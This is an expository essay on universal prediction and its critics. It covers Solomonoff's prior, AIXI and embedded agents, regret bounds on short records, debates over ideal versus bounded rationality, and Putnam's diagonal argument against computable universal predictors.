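A statistician who forecasts hospital admissions can notice when the model fails and replace it. An artificial agent that works in many settings will encounter some that its designers never considered, possibly with nobody there to replace its model. The designers could let it invent new hypotheses, but then its real prior is already wider than its initial list of hypotheses.

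Standard methods for training agents often assume that the rules of the environment never change, or that its present state contains everything relevant to its future. Universal prediction assumes only that the environment is computable. This would be true of any physical environment if a Turing machine can simulate every physical process. Most scientists accept that conjecture, although the physicist Roger Penrose has suggested that consciousness may involve physics that no machine can compute.

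An agent whose hypotheses exclude the truth also has no guarantee of finding it, because Bayes' rule multiplies each prior weight by a likelihood, so a hypothesis that starts at zero stays there. On the alternating tosses that the agent with three coin hypotheses failed to predict, the universal predictor would lose only a small fixed number of bits, since a very short program prints the sequence.

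These arguments favour giving some weight to every program, but many priors do that. Hutter argues for halving the weight with each extra bit of program length because no other prior with a short program of its own can improve the bound for any source by more than a constant. Forecasts from a narrow set of hypotheses can still be good without a guarantee, since a false hypothesis can predict the next few outcomes well.

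In their 2026 report, Genewein and colleagues acknowledge the more basic criticism that average performance over all computable worlds may be the wrong target for systems that have to work in this one. They reply that a designer who narrows the set of hypotheses makes strong additional assumptions, at least implicitly. That is true, but Norton would answer that many such assumptions are well-established facts.

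### Agents that predict themselves and each other

AIXI is not computable, so an environment that contains an AIXI agent is not in the set of all computable environments. If two AIXI agents interact, neither has a correct hypothesis about the other, and the guarantees no longer apply.

Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, address this by having each hypothesis describe a whole universe, including the agent, whereas AIXI's hypotheses describe only an environment outside the agent. The agent therefore has to predict its own actions as well as its observations. An agent that models a rival must also allow for the rival's model of the agent, and so on without end. The theory handles this regress with reflective oracles, hypothetical devices that answer questions about programs that can themselves consult the oracle. Where a definite answer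 would contradict itself, the oracle answers at random. Meulemans and colleagues prove that the true universe, with all its agents, is then among the hypotheses, so the agents' predictions of one another become consistent.

This changes how the agents behave. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. In standard game theory, betrayal is the rational choice even when the players are identical copies of one program. An agent that predicts itself can treat its own choice as evidence about its copy's choice, and so cooperate. Meulemans and colleagues show that the universal prior supports this reasoning. A program for a universe with two similar agents can describe their common features once, so it is shorter than a program for two unrelated agents and therefore gets more weight.

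This use of evidence is invalid under orthodox decision theory, because neither choice causes the other. Reflective oracles also take the theory further from anything a computer could run. But the problem they address is a practical one for narrow priors, because a model of a market or a negotiation may leave out the possibility that other participants are predicting the forecaster's behavior.

### What the guarantee is worth on a short record

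The main objection to universal prediction for an agent with little data is that the guarantee takes too long to become useful. Suppose the shortest program for the true source has 1,000 bits, and the agent forecasts 50 binary outcomes. The guarantee allows the universal predictor to lose up to 1,000 bits more than a predictor that knew the source, but guessing 50–50 every time loses only 50 bits in total. A domain-specific prior with eight equally weighted models loses at most log₂ 8, or 3 bits, more than the best of the eight.

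The local guarantee can be better even if all eight models are false. Suppose someone who knew the source would lose 0.4 bits per outcome, and the best local model loses 0.7. The table gives, in bits, the total loss from guessing and the most each of the two predictors could lose.

| Number of outcomes | Guessing 50–50 | Eight local models | Universal predictor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 50 | 38 | 1,020 |
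| 1,000 | 1,000 | 703 | 1,400 |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 3,503 | 3,000 |
| 100,000 | 100,000 | 70,003 | 41,000 |

The universal predictor's guarantee becomes better than guessing after about 1,700 outcomes, and better than the local predictor's guarantee after about 3,300. With a worse set of local models, it would become better than the local guarantee sooner.

The figure of 1,020 bits greatly overstates what the universal predictor would lose on 50 outcomes. A very short program computes the 50–50 forecast, so the predictor can lose only a constant more than 50 bits. But the bound doesn't guarantee that it will have learned anything useful by then. Hutter's results hold up to constants "of reasonable size", for which the paper gives the example of 100, or perhaps even 2³⁰ (about a billion). Even a constant of 100 bits is twice the loss from forecasting 50–50 on all 50 outcomes.

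A defender of universal prediction can reply that the comparison is unfair because the 3-bit figure leaves out the domain knowledge someone used to pick those eight models from a vast number of possibilities. Hutter proposes giving the universal predictor the same knowledge, either as an extra input that its programs can read or as earlier data placed before the new record. The comparison then depends on the length of the shortest program for the source given that knowledge. A source that takes 1,000 bits to describe from scratch may take only 3 bits to describe to someone who has read the relevant textbooks. Alternatively, a designer could choose a reference machine with the knowledge built in, so that the relevant models have very short programs.

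Chernov and colleagues prove a bound of this kind for the errors still to come after n outcomes:

future error ≤ (K(μ | first n outcomes) + K(n)) × ln 2 + a constant

The error here is the expected squared difference between forecasts and true probabilities, summed over all later outcomes. The first term is the length of the shortest program for the source, given the record so far as input. Their example is a sequence that repeats one complicated picture of 512 by 512 pixels. The original bound allows for more than six million errors, because describing such a picture can take that many bits. Once the predictor has seen the picture, a program only has to copy it, so the new bound falls to a constant.

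The term K(n) is the number of bits needed to specify the length of the record. For a million outcomes, it is at most about 29 bits plus a constant. It appears in the proof because the universal prior has to single out a mixture designed for records of exactly that length. Some such term is unavoidable, because a source might print a million 0s and then only 1s, and the record of 0s would give no warning of the change. Chernov and colleagues also prove a version in which this term depends on how untypical the record is for its source, so it does not grow with n for typical records.

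The reply works, but Hutter concedes most of the objection about short records. He admits that predictions for very short sequences can be arbitrary without background knowledge, because they depend on the choice of machine. Good forecasts from 50 outcomes therefore come from knowledge of the domain, as Norton holds. They still disagree about how an agent should get that knowledge. Norton relies on facts specific to each domain, whereas Hutter would have the agent learn them all from its whole past experience by a single method.

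A forecaster can keep both log-loss guarantees almost intact by dividing 99% of the prior weight equally among the eight local models and giving the other 1% to the universal prior. The upper bound on regret against the best local model rises from 3 bits to 3.01, and the bound against the 1,000-bit source rises from about 1,000 to about 1,007. If all eight local models forecast badly, the universal part eventually gets most of the weight. Almost all the difficulty of generality is therefore computational, and no finite amount of computation is enough to run the universal part exactly.

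## The view that limited reasoners need standards of their own

A third group of theorists doubts that a good limited reasoner is a scaled-down version of an unlimited one, as those who offer universal prediction as an ideal to approximate assume. This group thinks an ideal defined for unlimited computation may be the wrong kind of guide for an agent that has to choose what to compute.

### Ngo's argument against strong Bayesianism

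In *Against strong bayesianism* (2020), the AI researcher Richard Ngo distinguishes weak Bayesians from strong ones. Weak Bayesians think Bayesian methods are very often the right tool in statistics and machine learning. Strong Bayesians think Bayes' rule is the one correct way to reason from evidence and explains why other methods work when they do. Ngo objects only to the strong position, and cites the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky as someone who holds it.

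The argument starts from Blockhead, a machine imagined by the philosopher Ned Block that consists entirely of a lookup table. If the table listed the best action for every sequence of inputs that could occur within a million years, the machine would act exactly like a perfect reasoner for that long. Nobody could build it, because the table would need about 10³⁰ entries even for sequences of only 100 one-bit inputs. But Ngo's main point is that studying such a machine would reveal little about reasoning, because looking up an entry involves none.

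Ngo thinks the universal predictor has the same defect. It simulates every possible universe and drops those that contradict the data, so it never has to decide which hypotheses to consider or which evidence to ignore. A limited reasoner spends much of its effort on these decisions. Universal prediction and limited reasoning may be different kinds of process that happen to give the same answers when computing power is infinite.

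Ngo uses an invented dialogue to test whether the Bayesian ideal can still be a source of good habits. Bob recommends that Alice reason more like an ideal Bayesian, but he repeatedly has to talk her out of her attempts to do so.

| What an ideal Bayesian does | Bob's reason for not copying it |
| --- | --- |
| Never changes its mind because of old evidence | People have not worked out everything that their old evidence implies |
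| Considers every hypothesis, including deception by an evil demon | People have limited time |
| Uses hypotheses that each describe the whole universe | This is far too hard for people |
| Gains nothing by making predictions before it sees the data | Predictions stop people from inventing explanations afterwards |

Bob falls back on advice such as starting from base rates and updating often. Alice replies that statisticians who reject Bayesianism give the same advice. Ngo concludes that people use intuition to decide which parts of the Bayesian ideal to copy, then credit the ideal for the result. Ngo would still treat a probability as something people derive from prior beliefs and evidence and then test with a proper scoring rule such as log loss, and doing so requires no proof about unlimited reasoners.

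The point about old evidence is the most damaging of the four. Astronomers already had the observations of Mercury's orbit when Einstein showed that his theory accounted for them, so the new information was his calculation. *Embedded Agency* (2019) explains that a Bayesian agent already knows every consequence of its beliefs, whereas real agents never finish working theirs out. Greco (2025) argues in *Humility and Complexity* that only a logically omniscient agent could follow the open-minded rule of giving every coherent hypothesis some probability.

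### Replies from the ideal's defenders

One reader of Ngo's essay compared universal induction to the Carnot engine, an idealised heat engine that no real engine can beat. Writing thermodynamic equations on a car's engine doesn't improve it, but a good engine designer knows them. The comparison is a fair answer to Alice, who tries to copy the ideal directly, but it is less helpful for measuring progress. Carnot's formula shows that an engine working between 600 and 300 kelvin can turn at most half its heat into work, so the designer of an engine that turns 30% into work knows how far it is from the limit. Nobody can calculate the equivalent figure for the universal predictor on a real record.

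Another reader described using Bayes' rule to repair a company's spelling and grammar checker. Its code multiplied a prior by a measure of the evidence, but the engineers no longer knew this because the calculation was spread over many files. Two exponents that should have been equal had different values, which the engineers had chosen because they fitted the data best. The reader looked for the reason and found that some of the test data had also been in the training data, so the apparent improvement wasn't real. This is good evidence that Bayes' rule can help people find mistakes, but it doesn't support universal induction in particular, because the checker had a narrow task and a narrow prior.

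One commenter sarcastically pointed out that scientists learn from infinite limits all the time. Thermodynamics treats a gas as if it had infinitely many particles, and computer scientists compare algorithms by how their running times grow as inputs get ever larger. Another commenter answered that such limits sometimes mislead, so people who use one in a new field should show that it works there. For example, the matrix multiplication methods that are fastest in the limit are impractical. Ngo admitted to having no general rule for telling useful abstractions from useless ones, but warned that people easily overrate the existing mathematics of intelligence because proofs look like concrete progress.

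A reader who works on failures among interacting AI systems defended Bayesian agents as useful fictions. Economists can define ideas such as costly signalling precisely by modelling traders as having definite beliefs and preferences, even if the traders don't calculate anything. Ngo accepts this for very simple models, but compares calling real agents "boundedly rational" to calling real animals "boundedly sized", as if infinitely large animals were the natural starting point. The reader replied that critics should judge such models one application at a time. That seems right, because a model can be used to predict what traders do even if it doesn't show how they should think.

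Ngo later moved somewhat towards the other side. *Excerpt from Arbital Solomonoff induction dialogue* (Ngo, 2021) republishes part of a dialogue by Yudkowsky in which a sceptic makes a similar objection. The sceptic says that natural selection produced human intelligence, but population genetics doesn't explain how intelligence works. Similarly, universal induction may favour programs that reason well without being an account of good reasoning. The character who defends universal induction agrees. Ngo thought the remaining disagreement was about whether researchers should look for a better formal ideal or study how intelligence works in practice, and still preferred the latter.

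Commenters on that post argued about what someone should run on an enormous but finite computer. Jameson Quinn would still use efficient approximations, which skip irrelevant parts of a simulation and divide resources sensibly. Quinn thought these look more like intelligence than running every program does, and also pointed out that the method that works best with infinite computation need not work best when every method gets the same finite amount.

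Yudkowsky replied that on a "Grahamputer" a simple bounded version of universal induction would match the ideal for all practical purposes. The computer is named after Graham's number, which has too many digits to fit in the observable universe. It could include a simulation of our whole universe among its hypotheses, so it would need no clever shortcuts. He made one exception for worlds that contain other agents of equal size.

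Yudkowsky's point about the Grahamputer is right but of little help to an agent with ordinary hardware. There are about 2.5 × 10³⁰ possible programs of up to 100 bits, and a machine that tried a billion every second would take 80 trillion years to try them all. An agent facing a search that large has to rely almost entirely on shortcuts.

### Carr's defence of ideal standards

Philosophers have a parallel dispute about which rules of belief apply to people. Ideal epistemology studies what a believer with unlimited computing power would believe. Its rules typically include certainty about every logical truth, perfectly precise probabilities and immediate updating. No human can follow them, so critics call them pointless. Carr (2022), in *Why Ideal Epistemology?*, replies that the rules still apply to people, who fail to meet them.

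Carr compares the standards for limited and ideal people to the rules of a library. Borrowers ought to return a book by 6 p.m. on the due date. If a borrower is still an hour away at 5:40, they ought to return it the next day and pay a fine. The two instructions don't conflict, because both come from one ranking of outcomes and the second takes the delay as given. Similarly, people ought never to forget evidence, but if they do, their beliefs ought to fit what they still remember. The standards for limited and ideal people differ only in which limitations they take as given.

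Carr argues that the top of the ranking is worth studying, even though nobody reaches it, because only the standards there are free of convention and of arbitrary dependence on context. The theorem that every whole number is the sum of four squares (23, for instance, is 9 + 9 + 4 + 1) follows from the axioms of arithmetic. Someone who jumps straight from the axioms to the theorem therefore makes a valid inference, but most people would call it a lucky guess. Communities accept a small set of simple steps as rational, partly so that members can trust each other's conclusions, and a different set would have worked as well.

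The choice of which flaws to excuse looks equally arbitrary to Carr. People excuse slow calculation and limited memory but not an inflated opinion of one's own driving, although all three are common and people can improve on them with effort.

Carr's defence supports strong Bayesians less than they might want, because Carr denies that moving closer to the ideal always makes a limited believer more rational. An ideal believer is allowed to accept the four-squares theorem without intermediate steps, but the standards for ordinary people forbid this. Someone can therefore accept Carr's case for studying the ideal and also accept Ngo's complaint about copying it.

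### Thorstad's case for bounded rationality

Thorstad (2023), in *Why bounded rationality (in epistemology)?*, treats thinking like any other activity that takes effort. Someone who could walk from Oxford to London may still be irrational not to take the train, and it can likewise be irrational to carry out a long calculation one is able to do. Thorstad therefore judges the process of inquiry as well as the beliefs it produces. Simple rules that ignore some of the evidence are often rational, either because they save effort or because a complicated rule would fit accidental features of the data. Each rule works well in some environments and badly in others, so it makes little sense to call a rule rational without specifying the environment in which people use it.

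To answer Carr, Thorstad proposes a boundary between limitations that excuse and limitations that don't. Cognitive scientists distinguish a mind's architecture, which stays constant over time and across tasks, from the beliefs and processes it contains. Working memory capacity is part of the architecture, so a standard for that mind should take it as given, but a poor choice of strategy is not, because the same mind could have used a better one. Thorstad admits that the boundary isn't perfectly sharp, but philosophers still use the boundary between culpable and innocent ignorance, which isn't perfectly sharp either.

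Thorstad also does not think that standards for limited agents have to be conventional. A theorist can require agents to be as accurate as their architecture allows, without referring to what a community accepts. This answers Carr's general charge, but some methods may be equally accurate, and something other than accuracy would then have to decide between them.

*Robustness and the Distinctive Properties of Epistemic Ideals*, a 2026 reply to Carr, challenges the claim that the ideal is robust and argues that researchers need to confirm that results about idealised believers also hold in other settings. One commenter on Ngo's essay made a similar demand of people who rely on infinite limits.

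### Computability as a compromise

Thorstad holds that what is rational depends on an agent's abilities, so a question such as whether beliefs should obey the rules of probability may have no general answer. Lopez-Wild (2026), in *Computable Bayesian Epistemology*, looks for a standard that is the same for everyone but still respects limits, and proposes that if no computer program could follow a rule, no real agent ought to follow it. Lopez-Wild ignores differences in speed and memory, so the standard applies equally to a person, a laptop and a dog. Belot (2023), in *That Does Not Compute*, similarly counts it against a theory of chance if no computable agent could match its beliefs to the chances as rationality requires.

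Lopez-Wild uses this standard in an old argument about infinite lotteries. Bruno de Finetti thought that a person could reasonably regard every natural number as equally likely to win. Each number must then have probability zero, although the probability that some number wins is one. These probabilities break the rule of countable additivity, under which the probability that one of an infinite list of mutually exclusive events happens is the sum of their probabilities. They obey only the weaker rule of finite additivity, which covers finite lists.

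Lopez-Wild proves that no program can compute such probabilities. Suppose a program receives a set of numbers piece by piece and has to estimate the probability that the winner is in it. It must give a first estimate after a finite number of pieces, when it may have received only the numbers from 1 to 1,000. If these are the whole set, the correct answer is 0. If the set contains every number, the correct answer is 1. Any estimate is therefore off by at least one half in one of the two cases, and the same problem remains however many pieces the program waits for. Lopez-Wild concludes that the probabilities of a coherent, computable agent must be countably additive.

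The conclusion depends on how the agent receives the set. A program given the finite description "every number except 3 and 7" can answer 1 immediately, and it can answer 0 for any finite set given as a complete list. De Finetti's probabilities are easy to compute for this restricted collection of sets. Lopez-Wild acknowledges that the proof depends on a choice about which sets count as close to each other, and defends that choice as the most common one for ordered sets.

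Countable additivity matters for priors over infinitely many hypotheses. Without it, a forecaster could give every program a weight of zero and the whole collection a weight of one. Bayes' rule could then never raise the weight of any single program above zero.

The philosopher Hilary Putnam wanted a system of inductive reasoning that could express scientific hypotheses, which requires at least arithmetic, and whose probabilities reasoners could work out. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) shows that these aims conflict. In a framework that Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir published in 1982, true statements of arithmetic have probability 1 and false ones have probability 0. A program that could calculate these probabilities even roughly would settle every question in arithmetic, which logicians have proved impossible. The paper also considers a weaker framework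 based on what mathematicians can prove, but the probabilities in that framework are still not computable. A forecaster who considers only three coins avoids the problem, because the hypotheses don't include claims about arithmetic in general.

Some researchers want to build a positive theory on the same foundation. *Bayesian Convergence for Computably Bounded Agents* (Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando, 2025) uses computable probability to study how such agents' beliefs converge to the truth. The abstract of a University of Oxford DPhil seminar (2025) suggests that Carr's reasons for valuing ideal models apply equally well to ideal models of computationally bounded learners.

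Computability is too permissive a standard, because even a forecast that takes 80 trillion years is computable. Lopez-Wild's results can show that a rule is beyond every real agent, but they don't show which of the remaining methods an agent with only a second to forecast should use.

### Bounded optimality

Bounded optimality addresses that question by judging programs instead of individual beliefs or decisions. Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian formally defined it in 1995. Given a particular machine, a range of environments and a measure of success, the bounded-optimal program is the one with the highest expected success in those environments when run on that machine. A very similar criterion, which Thorstad takes from cognitive science work by Andrew Howes and colleagues, is met when behaviour maximises expected utility given the agent's architecture and task.

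Suppose a machine must make yes-or-no forecasts by a deadline, and a late forecast counts as 50–50. Its designer can choose among three programs. The numbers are invented, and the losses are in bits per forecast.

| Program | Time needed | Loss with half a second | Loss with 5 seconds | Loss with 5 minutes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always state the base rate | 0.01 seconds | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
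| Mix 8 models | 0.8 seconds | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Mix 1,000 models | 100 seconds | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

Each program is best at one of the deadlines. With half a second, the best program doesn't update on evidence at all, and making it more like an ideal Bayesian would make its forecasts worse. With 5 minutes, the broad mixture forecasts best. By the standard of bounded optimality, then, neither narrow nor broad priors are better in general.

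It also depends on details of the hardware that may seem irrelevant to intelligence. In the discussion of Ngo's 2021 post, Donald Hobson pointed out that if a programming language has a built-in function for multiplying matrices that is twice as fast as any alternative, programs that use it will beat programs that don't, whatever their other merits. He suggested treating two algorithms as equivalent if each can match the other when given polynomially more computation. This removes the dependence on small tricks, but also removes differences that matter in practice, because squaring the computation counts as a polynomial increase and turns a million steps into a trillion.

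A designer who calculates an agent's expected success must choose a range of environments and decide how likely each one is, which amounts to choosing a prior. Bounded optimality therefore moves the problem of choosing a prior from the agent to the designer. The designer may have more time and knowledge, but still faces the problem that Norton and Hutter disagree about.

### The cost of deciding how much to compute

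A sensible agent seems to need a rule such as "calculate further only if the improvement is worth the extra computation". But applying the rule also takes computation, so the agent would have to work out whether applying it is worthwhile, then whether working that out is worthwhile, and so on without end.

Finding out whether a calculation is worthwhile can easily cost more than the calculation gains. Suppose another minute of calculation improves a forecast by £1 and costs 60p, for a net gain of 40p. If it costs 50p to discover this, an agent that checks before calculating loses 10p overall, while an agent that calculates out of habit gains 40p without knowing that the calculation is worthwhile.

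Bounded optimality avoids the regress because it doesn't require the agent to justify each step. Every program does some definite amount of checking, possibly none, and its score already includes the cost. Sometimes the best program checks. If the extra minute is worth £10 in one case out of ten and nothing in the others, habit earns 40p on average, but a program that spends 50p on finding out which case it faces earns 44p. A program that also considered whether to check would have to earn back the cost of considering it.

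Searching for the best program also takes computation, so the regress returns for whoever has to find it. A designer can spread the cost of the search over many uses. If a search costs £1,000 and finds the program that earns 4p more per forecast, the search pays for itself after 25,000 forecasts. An agent that faces an unfamiliar problem alone can't spread the cost this way, and has to rely on methods it already has from evolution, training or earlier experience.

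No complete decision theory yet accounts for the computation that reasoning requires. *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning* (2017) describes such a theory as a goal for future work and calls existing resource-bounded versions of AIXI and Solomonoff's prior somewhat ad hoc. It adds that researchers who had defined the best decision rule might still have to work out how to construct it.

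### What would count as a refutation

Ngo complained that strong Bayesianism, as its supporters usually present it, is impossible to test. One supporter answered that a method which outperforms the ideal would refute it, at least where someone can calculate what the ideal would do. This concession is weaker than it sounds, because no method has a lower expected log loss than the mixture when judged by the forecaster's own prior, so a rival can win only on particular sequences. The constant forecast of 0.5 beat the three-coin mixture on five heads and five tails, but nobody would give up Bayes' rule because of that, since a supporter can always blame the prior.

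Ngo's claim is easier to test. It would be less plausible if people who learned the mathematics of the ideal reasoned or designed systems better than people who learned only the separate pieces of advice. The spelling checker story suggests they do, but it is a single case, and nobody knows whether an engineer without the theory would have found the same mistake.

Carr challenges sceptics to say what happens as reasoners' limitations disappear. If conventions about belief exist to help people reach the truth, then better reasoners would need better conventions, and unlimited reasoners would end up with the ideal rules. To resist this conclusion, a sceptic would have to deny that anyone can evaluate an unlimited reasoner, or give up the link between rationality and truth. Carr's own position would fail if the ideal rules also depended on convention.

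Thorstad would want a great deal of evidence before accepting that cognitive science has no principled way to identify a mind's architecture, but accepts that particular shortcuts can be tested in the ordinary way. A critic of a shortcut has to show that it fails often in the conditions where its defenders recommend it. A laboratory experiment in which it fails is not enough, because every shortcut fails somewhere.

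In principle, one better program for the same machine and environments is enough to refute a claim of bounded optimality. Proving the claim is much harder, because it requires showing that no other program the machine could run would do better.

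## Whether universal prediction can be computed or approximated

No computer can run the universal predictor exactly. The reason goes back to an argument that Hilary Putnam published in 1963 against the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who was trying to write down a formal logic of induction. Sterkenburg reconstructs the argument in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* from two conditions on such a logic. The logic should eventually detect every computable pattern, because Putnam thought that scientists' actual methods would, and it should be computable, because otherwise nobody could follow it. Putnam proved that no predictor can meet both conditions.

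### Putnam's diagonal argument

Take any program that forecasts a sequence of 0s and 1s, and suppose that it states its probabilities as exact fractions. Someone with a copy of the program can build a sequence that defeats it:

1. Run the predictor on the outcomes so far.
2. If it gives 0 a probability above one half, make the next outcome 1. Otherwise make it 0.
3. Go back to line 1.

The predictor gives every outcome in this sequence a probability of one half or less, so its loss is at least one bit each time. But these three lines are a program, so the sequence is computable. The predictor therefore misses at least one computable pattern, regardless of how it makes its predictions.

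The table applies the recipe to Laplace's rule, which sets the probability of a 0 at (number of 0s so far + 1) / (number of outcomes so far + 2). Bayes' own prior gives the same forecasts.

| Outcomes so far | Probability of 0 | Next outcome | Loss in bits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 2/3 | 1 | 1.58 |
| 01 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| 010 | 3/5 | 1 | 1.32 |
| 0101 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
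| 01010 | 4/7 | 1 | 1.22 |

The result is the alternating sequence 010101..., which most people would learn to predict within a few outcomes. A designer could repair the predictor by giving half the prior weight to this sequence. The repaired predictor gives the first 0 a probability of 3/4, so the recipe now starts with a 1. That rules out the alternating sequence, and the recipe continues with 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1. Each repaired predictor has its own diagonal sequence.

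The same argument shows that the universal predictor is uncomputable (Leike and Hutter, 2015, *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*). Suppose a program could compute the predictor's forecasts. The predictor's diagonal sequence would then be computable too, perhaps by a program of 1,000 bits. The regret bound would limit the total loss on that sequence to about 1,000 bits, but the way the sequence is constructed forces a loss of at least 2,000 bits over 2,000 outcomes, so no program can compute the forecasts.

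Carnap doubted that a logic of induction had to cover every computable pattern. One of Putnam's examples was a law that makes the objects at prime-numbered positions red, and Carnap answered that no physicist would seriously consider it. Diagonal sequences can be even stranger, because whatever produces one has to do the equivalent of running the predictor. A rival trader with a copy of the program might do that, but the weather does not. Putnam's result therefore rules out a guarantee of success on every computable pattern, but it gives little reason to expect failure on ordinary data. However, a simple predictor such as Laplace's rule can have a very simple diagonal sequence, which could easily occur without an opponent.

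Putnam believed that scientists escape the argument by proposing new hypotheses and accepting the first one on the list that fits the data. Kevin Kelly, Cory Juhl and Clark Glymour replied in 1994 that this method needs hypotheses supplied from outside, and that a Bayesian could use the same ones. No program can generate a list that covers every computable hypothesis. An agent that invents its hypotheses by running a program is still a computable predictor, so it also misses some computable pattern.

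### How Solomonoff and Levin tried to escape

To mix all computable sources, a program would need a list of exactly those programs that keep producing output. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide in every case whether another will ever stop. Solomonoff (2009), in *Algorithmic Probability*, gives the example of a loop that starts with a whole number. As long as the number is above 4, the loop halves it if it is even, or triples it and adds 1 if it is odd. The loop had stopped for every starting number up to more than sixty million, but nobody knew whether it always would.

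Solomonoff's 1964 paper also suggested a way around the problem, which Leonid Levin made rigorous around 1970. Their approach includes every program, even those that print a few symbols and then run forever without printing more. A computer can list all of these programs by counting through all strings of bits. However, the probabilities of the possible next symbols then add up to less than 1. If 10% of the weight belongs to programs that stall after printing the data so far, the probabilities that the next symbol is 0 or 1 add up to only 90%. Mathematicians call such a distribution a semi-measure.

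The universal prior is a semi-measure, and it is semi-computable, which means that a program can approximate its values from below. The program runs all possible programs in parallel and adds 2^(−length) to its estimate for each one that prints the data. The estimate never decreases and converges to the true value, but nobody can tell how far below that value it still is.

This seems to block Putnam's recipe, because someone building the diagonal sequence may wait forever to learn whether a forecast is above one half. The universal prior also belongs to the class of semi-computable semi-measures and gives every member positive weight, so weaker versions of Putnam's two conditions appear compatible.

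The escape fails because a forecast is a ratio. To find the probability that the next symbol is 0, the predictor divides the prior probability of the data followed by a 0 by the prior probability of the data alone. Estimates of both numbers rise over time, so the ratio can move either way. Leike and Hutter proved that the forecasts are not semi-computable, and Sterkenburg gives a shorter proof:

1. Suppose a program could approach the forecasts from below.
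2. Write 1s until the estimated probability of another 1 passes one half. This must happen eventually, because an endless run of 1s is computable and the universal predictor learns it.
3. The true probability is now certainly above one half, since the estimate never exceeds it. Write a 0.
4. Go back to line 2 and continue for ever.

The resulting sequence is computable, but the predictor gives each of its infinitely many 0s a probability below one half. This contradicts the guarantee that the universal predictor's forecasts converge on every computable sequence.

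The forecasts are only limit-computable, meaning that a program can produce estimates that eventually settle on the right value but may move away from it on the way. Sterkenburg shows that no predictor is universal among all limit-computable ones, because Putnam's original recipe also works at this level and at every higher level of the standard hierarchy of uncomputability.

### What a forecaster can do today

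Leike and Hutter compare limit-computability to an anytime algorithm, which a user can stop at any moment to get a preliminary answer. In the example below, which uses invented times and lengths, a computer searches for programs that print the data so far and finds four, listed in the order it finds them.

| Time | Length of new program | Its next symbol | Estimated probability of 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
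| 1 second | 20 bits | 0 | 1 |
| 1 minute | 19 bits | 1 | 0.33 |
| 1 day | 18 bits | 0 | 0.71 |
| 1 year | 17 bits | 1 | 0.33 |

The swings must eventually die down, because the weights of all programs add up to at most one. But a forecaster can't tell when they have, because a short program that has printed nothing for a year may still print the data tomorrow.

Someone who must forecast today needs a rule for when to stop the search. A forecaster can follow the rule only if a program can carry it out, and in that case the search and the rule together form a computable predictor, to which Putnam's argument applies. Sterkenburg concludes that being able to approximate the universal predictor does not make it usable.

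Leike and Hutter treat limit-computability as the minimum for a useful ideal, since an ordinary computer cannot even approach an ideal that lacks it. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) proves that AIXI, a related ideal agent, is not limit-computable as usually defined. A version that can accept actions whose expected reward is within a chosen margin of the best is limit-computable.

Solomonoff considered the incomputability harmless. He thought practical forecasters rarely need to know how far they are from the ideal, but do need to estimate their future errors and to search for and compare models well. They can estimate future errors by testing a model on data held back from its training. He compared models by adding the length of each model's program to its log loss on the data, with lower totals being better. A 50-bit model with a log loss of 700 bits scores 750, so it ranks above a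 200-bit model with a log loss of 600 bits, which scores 800.

This is a sensible way to forecast, but testing on held-back data works just as well for a predictor with a narrow prior. Such testing also assumes that future data will resemble the held-back data. A diagonal sequence or an ordinary change in the world can violate that assumption.

### Putting a limit on time

The simplest computable version of the universal prior includes only programs up to a certain length and stops each of them after a fixed number of steps. The mixture has the usual regret bound, but only against programs that finish within these limits. The maximum length grows slowly with computing power, because each extra bit doubles the number of programs. Ten times as much computation adds about 3.3 bits, and a million times as much adds about 20.

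A more gradual approach gives slow programs less weight. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a prior that does this, called a speed prior. *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (2016) introduces another speed prior and proves a bound on its loss for every source that a program can compute in polynomial time. Schmidhuber's version has no comparable bound, except for data drawn from a similar prior.

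Both speed priors are computable, but the known methods take exponential time for Schmidhuber's prior and doubly exponential time for the new one. At 2ⁿ steps for n outcomes, 50 outcomes would take about 10¹⁵ steps. At 2 to the power 2ⁿ, ten outcomes would take a number of steps with 309 digits. When a program can compute the sequence itself in polynomial time, the times fall to polynomial for Schmidhuber's prior and exponential for the new one.

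Putnam's argument also shows that no algorithm can always compute the new speed prior's forecasts in polynomial time. If one could, a program could also build the prior's diagonal sequence in polynomial time. The loss bound would then imply good forecasts on a sequence constructed to make them wrong.

Approximation can also preserve average performance while substantially reducing performance on individual tasks, as *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) proves. For example, an average extra loss of 0.01 bits is compatible with an extra loss of 10 bits on a task that has a thousandth of the total weight. An agent that mostly meets that task would gain little from the good average. The results cover only test sequences as long as those used in training, not longer ones.

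### What depends on the choice of machine

The universal prior depends on a reference machine, because a program that is short in one programming language may be long in another. The invariance theorem limits this difference in length. If 200 bits are enough to make machine A imitate machine B, then any string with an n-bit program on B has a program of at most n + 200 bits on A. For a string of a million symbols, a difference of 200 bits hardly matters. According to the obituary *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*, Andrei Kolmogorov, who reached the idea independently, thought this limit made complexity almost free of arbitrary choices.

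The choice of machine matters a great deal when the record is short. In the earlier example with the data 010101, programs of 10, 14 and 14 bits gave the next 0 a probability of 0.94. Another machine might have a two-bit instruction for "print 01 three times, then 1s for ever", and need one extra bit for every other program. On this machine, the probability of a 0 is about 0.002. If a 0 appears anyway, it rules out the two-bit program, and the two machines' predictions nearly agree again. But the designer could equally have built in a program that follows the pattern for a million symbols before departing from it.

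If someone chooses two machines before collecting data, the theorem therefore limits the difference between the predictors' total losses to a constant. But someone who already has the data can find a machine that makes almost any forecast. Even when the machines are chosen first, the constant can allow large differences in early forecasts. A difference of 200 bits over 50 outcomes, for example, allows one predictor to give every actual outcome a sixteenth of the probability that the other gives it.

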